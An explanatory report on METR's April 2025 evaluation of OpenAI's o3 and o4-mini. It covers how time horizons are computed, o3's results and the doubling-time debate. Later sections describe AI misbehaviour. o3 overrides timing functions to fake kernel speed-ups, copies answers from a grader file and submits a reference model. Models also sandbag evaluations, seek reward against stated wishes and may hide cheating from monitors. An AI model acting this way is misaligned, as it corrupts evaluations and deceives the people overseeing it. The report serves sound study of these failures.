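# METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: time horizons, doubling times and reward hacking

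## What a time horizon is and how METR calculates it

In April 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. A commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* said this mattered because the previous leader, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out less than two months earlier with a figure of 54 minutes, and because o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin.

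The hour and a half is o3's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's March 2025 paper, introduced the measure to get around a weakness of ordinary benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. At first, models fail nearly all of them, but within a few years newer models solve nearly all of them, and the benchmark can no longer measure progress. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the team wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of progress. Human time can serve as that axis because it ranges continuously from seconds to days.

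### The tasks

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) provided 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a minute to 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because early models such as GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer, and extending the trend line back to 2019 required tasks those models could sometimes complete.

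A typical SWAA task is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, based on their names (credentials.txt). A medium task, at 56 minutes, is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. One of the eight-hour RE-Bench problems starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, are in scrambled order. The goal is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

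METR scores every task with code, without a human judge. This is one reason the tasks focus on software, since a program can check whether a script works but not whether a short story is good. Rein said in the AXRP interview that METR also focuses on software because the dangers it worries about most depend on AI being good at programming, hacking and AI research, and because AI companies put much of their effort into the same areas. He conceded that the companies' focus on these areas could make AI look more capable in general than it is.

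The original suite had only 14 tasks that take eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced a larger suite of 228 tasks.

### Timing people

METR pays contractors to do the tasks and times them. The contractors are professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens to catch cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. On RE-Bench, everyone gets eight hours to score as high as possible, so METR rates those tasks at eight hours instead of measuring how long they take. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a web app that could time them more precisely. In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

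A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps people who take far longer than others from dominating the result. In METR's (2026) list of the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated that ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

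METR discards failed attempts, which is harder to defend. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. If a contractor gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours, so ignoring failures may make the ratings of long tasks too low. Kwa and colleagues reply that many people failed for reasons unrelated to how hard the task would be for a model: they got bored, lacked the expertise, or were paid in a way that made it sensible to quit early and move on.

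Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, who were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. The result was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low, for the reasons just given, so the fact that METR reported the same figure for o3 a month later does not show that o3 had matched the contractors.

Researchers estimated how long humans would take on 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time. The share of tasks with estimated times later grew to 29% in the 228-task suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian. Both measured and estimated times are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers'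 estimates fall within a factor of four.

### From attempts to a curve

A language model only produces text, so METR places it in a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands on a computer and shows it the results. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each model makes about eight attempts at each task, with the same resources as the contractors and no task-specific hints.

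METR then converts the result of every attempt to a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. In HCAST, this is the target score that the contractors had to reach, and in RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails, separately for each model:

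p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model completes a given task.
- t is the task's human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR already has t for every task, so it finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When a task's length t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Near-duplicate tasks get less weight in the fit. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

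Nguyen and Fithian write the same model with base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling of task length. For an AI model with h = 90 minutes and an illustrative β of 0.6, a 45-minute task is one halving below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6), or about 65%. A six-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

The same curve yields an 80% time horizon. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, and 90 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 18 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because h and β fix the whole curve, the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Kwa points out in METR's list of limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

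To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its data, first of task families, then of tasks, then of attempts. It refits the curve each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting time horizon estimates. This range accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for errors in the human times or a curve of the wrong shape.

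The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, using the later suite and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but climbs at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons near 90 minutes lie beyond the flat stretch, which is somewhat reassuring for o3's result. The fitted curve also flattens when a model fails a few trivial tasks, which, according to METR, tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. METR's code made the curves slightly too flat until March 2026, when a correction lowered the 50% horizons of the newest models by up to 20%.

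### Common misreadings

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the work a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work unattended. The formula doesn't include the model's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group keeps its current estimates, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 90-minute horizon may therefore finish work that takes a person 90 minutes in a fraction of that time.

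Some models pass tasks well above their time horizon and fail others well below it, so the horizon is not the longest task a model can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it that way before giving the correct method further down. The 50% success rate also combines tasks a model passes or fails consistently with tasks where its results vary. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks a model will reliably pass and which it will reliably fail, and that matters a good deal to someone deciding what to hand over to an AI.

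Time horizon is also a poor measure of intellectual work in general. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, and METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) observed. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, as Kwa reports in METR's list. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and nobody else to deal with. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

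A 90-minute horizon refers to the time taken by contractors who are capable but unfamiliar with each task, like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this slows them down, using a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Across the issues that contractors attempted, they took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If those ratios held generally, a 90-minute horizon would correspond to between five and 18 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. A few issues from one repository cannot establish that, but they are enough to rule out reading "90 minutes" as 90 minutes of an experienced employee's work.

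### The trend as of March 2025

The trend across models is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the rate of growth barely changes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes according to the paper's abstract, or 59 minutes according to its more detailed results. An increase from two seconds to 50 minutes is a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years.

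The fitted line gave a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months. A later revision of the paper, which included o3, changed this only slightly, to 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace. In the March version, Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had only a few models from that period.

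## The o3 and o4-mini results and how certain they are

In April 2025, METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day. OpenAI (2025) included both estimates in the models' system card, the safety document it published with them on April 16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 54 minutes, so o3's was about two thirds longer and o4-mini's about 40% longer.

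### How METR tested the models

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, which are versions OpenAI saved before the models were finished. The April scores therefore don't strictly apply to the models released to the public. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results with METR and helped METR interpret the results of METR's own tests. According to OpenAI, the work took 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the test period as three weeks, which matches if OpenAI was counting working days.

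Fifteen days is close to the minimum for this kind of work, and in April 2025 METR had two models to evaluate. METR now says a typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves, then choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. The full suite takes about 1,000 attempts, which could in theory finish in a day, but the software often breaks and METR has to restart. Finally, reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

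A short schedule leaves little time for elicitation, which means adjusting the scaffold and prompts until a model performs as well as it can. Kwa and colleagues found that good elicitation can make a very large difference. They spent two to three engineer-weeks eliciting each of two models, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran all their other models, including o3, on existing scaffolds with at most minor changes. They therefore call their results a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do.

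Other testers complained before o3's release that they had too little time. TechBriefly (2025) reported that these testers, whom it did not name, expected less than a week with the model. OpenAI had given them six months with GPT-4, and they had found worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's general approach as "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". METR had at least twice as long as those testers described, but still far too little time to find a capability that takes two months to find.

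### Different task sets and token budgets

OpenAI's system card says the new scores are not directly comparable with METR's previous work because METR had updated its tasks since March. A METR staff member, answering questions online, said the updates were newer tasks, clarifications and bug fixes, not a change of direction. METR had also retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks, so the comparison between models in the bar chart of headline scores was fair.

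The chart of time horizons against release dates used the original tasks, so METR also ran o3 and o4-mini on those to plot them alongside the older models. METR had two sets of results for o3 from the start, one for comparing the model with its rivals and one for the long-term trend.

A questioner in the same discussion suggested that token limits might have made the comparison unfair. By their reading, o3 and o4-mini could use up to 16 million tokens on an HCAST task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only 2 million. If Claude was running out of tokens, part of o3's lead came from its larger budget. The METR staff member replied that the group had chosen 2 million as high enough not to hold a model back, since performance seemed to level off quite early. The staff member mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, but said that the choice was possibly out of date and that a colleague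 was looking into it.

The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues gives METR's answer some support. Every model they studied did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below their token limits. The paper's cost data leave out o3 and o4-mini, so they don't show whether those two models needed the extra tokens.

### Why o3 seemed to do badly on RE-Bench

Some readers were puzzled that o3 had the longest time horizon but did poorly in METR's separate chart for RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The forum question *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* asked whether the trend was continuing or about to break down.

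One reply pointed out that the RE-Bench result came from just five tasks, so a single bad task affects a fifth of it, while the time horizon came from almost 200. Another reply said that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks longer than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about zero, including some longer than four hours that no earlier model had done well on, so o3 had not reached a general limit on task length. The same person guessed that OpenAI had trained the models on problems more like HCAST than RE-Bench. METR also scored successful cheating as zero, which would lower o3's result on any task where it cheated.

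The revised paper complicates all of these explanations, because in it o3 does far better than Claude on RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues give these average success rates:

| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |

The scoring method may explain the contradiction. To calculate the time horizon, METR converts RE-Bench's graded scores to pass or fail, using the human average as the threshold. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. Claude evidently made a good deal of progress on long tasks without reaching the human standard, which would raise its result on a chart of average scores but not its pass rate.

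RE-Bench's five tasks are too few to rank models by, but they can change a time horizon substantially. When METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, without the publicly available tasks, it fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks.

### Later estimates for o3

METR calls its original suite of 170 tasks TH1 and the January 2026 revision, with 228 tasks, TH1.1. Its published estimates for o3 have moved as follows:

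| Source | Tasks | o3's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1 | 170 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 |
| Kwa and colleagues, revised paper | 170 | 110 minutes | – |
| METR, TH1.1 | 228 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |

The first two figures differ by 16 minutes, although both come from a suite of 170 tasks. That difference is small compared with an interval of 48 to 165 minutes.

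For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks after the original paper. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring was faulty or it was easy to cheat on. The revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, though METR has measured human times for only five of them. The revision also changed the estimated doubling times.

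METR switched evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, it ran o3 on both suites with both programs:

| Software | Original tasks | TH1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing only the software cut o3's time horizon on the original tasks by 16 minutes. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and took this as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference, so the rise to 121 minutes must come mainly from the change in tasks, with some random variation between runs.

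Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose much less, from 56 minutes on TH1 to 60 on TH1.1, so o3's horizon went from about 1.7 times Claude's to twice. The models' confidence intervals overlap on both suites, but this makes o3's lead look less certain than it is, because an easy suite raises every model's horizon together. It is therefore safer to say that o3 was ahead of Claude than to say how many minutes over an hour o3's horizon was.

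The 121-minute estimate for o3 predates March 2026, when METR corrected curves that had been too flat. METR says the error had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models the most, lowered those of weak models and had less effect on models in between. Its written account gives no new figure for o3, but the change was probably small because o3 was no longer among the strongest models. The leading model by then had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the largest reduction METR reports, 20%, would leave o3 at about 97 minutes.

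The choice of tasks matters more. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 advanced. The fitted curve uses every task in the suite, but those near a model's horizon are the most informative about where its success rate crosses 50%. The post argues that 14 tasks are too few to support large conclusions about AI timelines or the merits of individual models.

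METR agrees that the selection of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. According to METR's rough analysis, these errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, including o3. The TH1.1 interval, from about 1 hour 15 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, is therefore a fair guide to what METR knows about o3's horizon, and the data don't justify quoting that horizon to the minute.

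### Whether o3 was dangerous or hiding its ability

METR did not consider its results a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, according to OpenAI's summary of the evaluation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly found that neither model met the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

METR's conclusion depends on o3 having tried its best. A model could deliberately score low to serve some goal of its own, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily be visible there. OpenAI's summary says detecting it reliably will probably require analysis of a model's internal reasoning.

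Apollo Research, an outside tester that looks for deception in models, found some evidence that the worry was realistic. It gave o3 and o4-mini a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. OpenAI reports that the models sometimes sandbagged evaluations or sabotaged tasks when this helped their goal and they could plausibly deny it, though they scored lower than o1 on these tests overall. METR gave o3 no such goal, so Apollo's result shows that o3 was capable of holding back, but not that it did so on METR's tasks.

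Ordinary under-elicitation would lower the score just as sandbagging would. In either case, o3 would be capable of more than METR measured. The system card acknowledges that testing a model's capabilities after training lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety. It suggests testing models during development, testing them for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. METR went further in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that capability tests before release are not enough on their own to manage the risks.

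OpenAI has since given outside testers closer access. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that places METR and three other groups in a secure on-site environment to evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

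## Reward hacking by o3 in METR's tests

METR caught o3 cheating during its tests. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all its task attempts, though the rate varied widely between tasks. The card's one worked example is Optimize a Kernel, a RE-Bench task in which the model has to speed up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) and a scoring program times the result. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by overriding the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time. This produced an implausibly high score whether or not the kernel was any faster.

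The 1% figure includes attempts to cheat on any task, successful or not, while the 5 in 24 (about 21%) includes only successful tampering on the kernel task. With so few runs, the true rate on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. Even 7% is well above 1%, so the average doesn't reliably show how often o3 cheats on a particular task.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup instead of doing the task. METR (2026) counted a run as cheating in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Under this definition, a kernel that is fast because of a strange but working algorithm is legitimate, and one that gives wrong answers because the model got the mathematics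 wrong is an ordinary failure.

Other cases are harder to classify. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave models multi-step data and programming tasks, including a search of a 50-megabyte log for certain records. In one run, o3 listed the folder's contents, found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it, taking two steps instead of about eight. The instructions didn't mention the file, so o3 broke no stated rule, and some people would call the shortcut resourceful. Thaman counts it as cheating because the answers came from outside the problem as set. Thaman also checked 50 runs that the classification software had flagged and found three false alarms, in which a model had listed a folder but never used what it found there.

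The word "reward" can also mislead, because a model gets no reward for a high score in a test like METR's. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for behaviour during training, when high scores do shape the model. Nishimura-Gasparian et al. call the same behaviour after training "specification gaming" and think it often arises from reward hacking during training, which would make o3's tampering a behaviour carried over from training.

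### What cheating does to the time horizon

According to OpenAI, METR scored successful hacks as zero, so only cheating that METR missed could have inflated o3's time horizon of about 90 minutes. OpenAI's account of the o3 evaluation doesn't match Thaman's claim that an agent that cheats on METR's time-horizon tasks gets a higher score without being detected.

Some cheating probably escapes reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a language model to review each run and checks that reviewer against known examples of cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helps more. But among models that show their reasoning,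 Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so a monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28%.

METR's rule of counting cheating runs as failures could also make a model look weaker than it is. If o3 overrides the timer, the run doesn't show whether it could have sped up the kernel honestly. On the kernel task, this could have lowered o3's success rate by at most 21 percentage points. Over the whole suite, a cheating rate of 1% has little effect compared with the factor-of-two uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The effect would be larger if the cheating was concentrated in the few RE-Bench tasks, which carry a lot of weight at the long end of the curve.

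For a model that cheats often, the rule can decide the result. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
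| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Does the model know that it is cheating?

A model might cheat even though it understands what the user wants, or it might cheat because it treats the test as a puzzle in which beating the scorer is allowed. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a model that cheats only when it treats a task as a game should behave better on real work.

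A software engineer tried to separate these possibilities by rerunning another RE-Bench task with o3. The task is to speed up a script that trains a language model, while keeping the trained model almost identical to a reference model. The obvious cheat is to skip the training and hand in a copy of the reference model. A language model judge marked all 10 of o3's runs as cheating. Telling o3 that it couldn't copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. The engineer then noticed that o3's messages mentioned a "scoreboard", and added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification. With this warning, 7 of 10 runs were genuine attempts.

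That result fits the game reading, since a rule from competitions worked where plain instructions had failed. It fits the other reading equally well, because a model that knew what it was doing might have stopped in response to the threat. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague about to go to lunch, o3 cheated again, which counts somewhat against the idea that it cheats only in games. But the engineer conceded that the story was obviously made up. The experiment was also small, and the engineer had tested the judge on only a few examples.

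*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test, run on the released o3 and on checkpoints from its training. The prompt contains a request for a number and a hint that a different kind of number will earn more reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned and unwanted, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation. When warned that a human would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. It did not follow the hint when the label was undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it was not just following any clue in the prompt.

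Other models' explanations are mixed. In one of Thaman's examples, a model planned to change the number of iterations in a speed test because this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm", as if it were an ordinary engineering decision. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it, but it also reports that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. There is good evidence that o3 could recognise an unwanted shortcut and take it anyway, at least late in training, but the evidence doesn't establish why. The toy environment's creator wrote of the late checkpoint's motives that "we can't tell what it is".

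### Does reinforcement learning teach models to cheat?

OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that score well, including any that cheat. Several studies published in 2026 tested whether this kind of training makes models more likely to cheat.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined checkpoints from an o3 training run that had not yet included any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, automatic graders preferred one style of Python code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the style their own grader supposedly prefers, the model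 is following the grader.

Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the preference for either stayed small. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed it to finish the job. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking, because a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about rewards.

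OpenAI researchers found a related change in o3's written reasoning. Over part of the same kind of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. But the rate of successful reward hacking they observed in the training environments stayed very low. If their monitoring was reliable, o3 cannot have learned to cheat mainly by repeating hacks that had often succeeded during that period. A general habit of working out how a task is scored would fit both findings better.

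Researchers can make a more direct comparison with models whose weights are public by testing versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs in eight settings, including customer service and sales as well as programming. In every pair, the later model cheated more, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

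Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and o4-mini in 8.4%, compared with 0.9% for the older GPT-4o. Two Claude 4.5 models had cheating rates of zero on the standard tasks, although their training also included some reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to raise the risk of cheating without making it inevitable, and the rest of the training matters a good deal.

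### Reducing it, and how current models compare

Changing the test environment has worked better than telling models not to cheat. When Thaman protected the scoring files, limited which files the models could read and added stricter checks, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models instructions not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to, and the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

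METR tested o3 as a single agent, but agents that work together can pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

By December 2026, cheating rates varied widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines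 cheating broadly. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because the definition is so broad, comparing these rates with METR's 1% for o3 can't show whether models have improved.

AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and attributed the differences between models largely to how developers train them. A very low rate of cheating may mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at hiding it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR wrote, it could become more worried that they had learned to evade detection.

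---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S3, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The researcher noted that the tool refused that post "under any address" and asked you to confirm that this copy may be used. I found no confirmation, so these items from your brief are missing: the 0.7% HCAST rate, the 43-fold RE-Bench comparison, the task on which every METR run cheated, the attempt to read nonexistent answers, METR's detection methods, and its follow-up tests (10 out of 10, the instructions not to cheat, and 14 of 20). I can add them if you confirm that the copy may be used.

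## Did time horizons start doubling every four months?

After the o3 result, some people concluded that the time horizons of the leading models were now doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 64, compared with about 11 for doubling every seven months.

The conclusion depends on three premises: that o3 was above the old trend by more than chance, that models since 2024 have followed a steeper line, and that the faster growth would last and carry over to ordinary work.

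### Was o3 above the old trend?

In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the 207-day trend, with a p-value of 0.006. If o3 had been on the trend, a gap at least this large would have appeared by chance about six times in a thousand. The result held when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit for unfinished tasks.

At first sight, o3's score looks too uncertain to support a four-month doubling time. METR's interval for it ran from 48 to 165 minutes, while CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* puts o3 only one to three months ahead of the curve for a seven-month doubling time, which means a horizon 10% to 35% longer than predicted.

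But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which raises or lowers every model's horizon together. On METR's logarithmic chart, this moves all the points by the same distance, so the slope of the line and o3's distance from it don't change.

In May 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a critic of the trend, objected that o3's position on it depended on an arbitrary date. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, 98 days after o1. Ruthenis argued that if METR had tested o3 then, the horizon would have appeared to grow from about 40 to 90 minutes in 98 days, which is more than fivefold every seven months. Extrapolating that pace to May gives a horizon of 4.6 hours, and no known model came close to that. The same model could therefore make progress look much faster or slower than expected, depending on when OpenAI let METR test it.

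A METR staff member replied that the trend uses models' public release dates, not METR's test dates, and that two models are too few to extrapolate from. A single model can easily deviate from the trend line by a couple of months or a factor of two, for instance because its developer changed the release schedule or because it works poorly with METR's scaffold. The thought experiment was also flawed because the o3 that OpenAI showed in December seems to have been a completely different model from the one METR tested.

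Ruthenis then partly withdrew the objection. He found that o3 was basically on trend if he left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought those two models did not belong on the same line because the industry had changed so much after ChatGPT. The remaining models doubled their horizons about every 130 days, so the trend that o3 fits was already faster than one doubling every seven months.

### Have models since 2024 followed a steeper line?

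Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024. They had low confidence in any trend for 2024 and 2025 because it covered only seven leading models. They also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and got about 70 days, which they warned was probably too short. The human time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks are too low, which shortens the measured horizons of weaker models and makes growth look faster.

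In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that, as of August 2025, time horizons had been doubling around every 135 days that year. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but the best model, GPT-5, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 had overtaken xAI's Grok 4, which tdo (2025) lists at 1 hour 50 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

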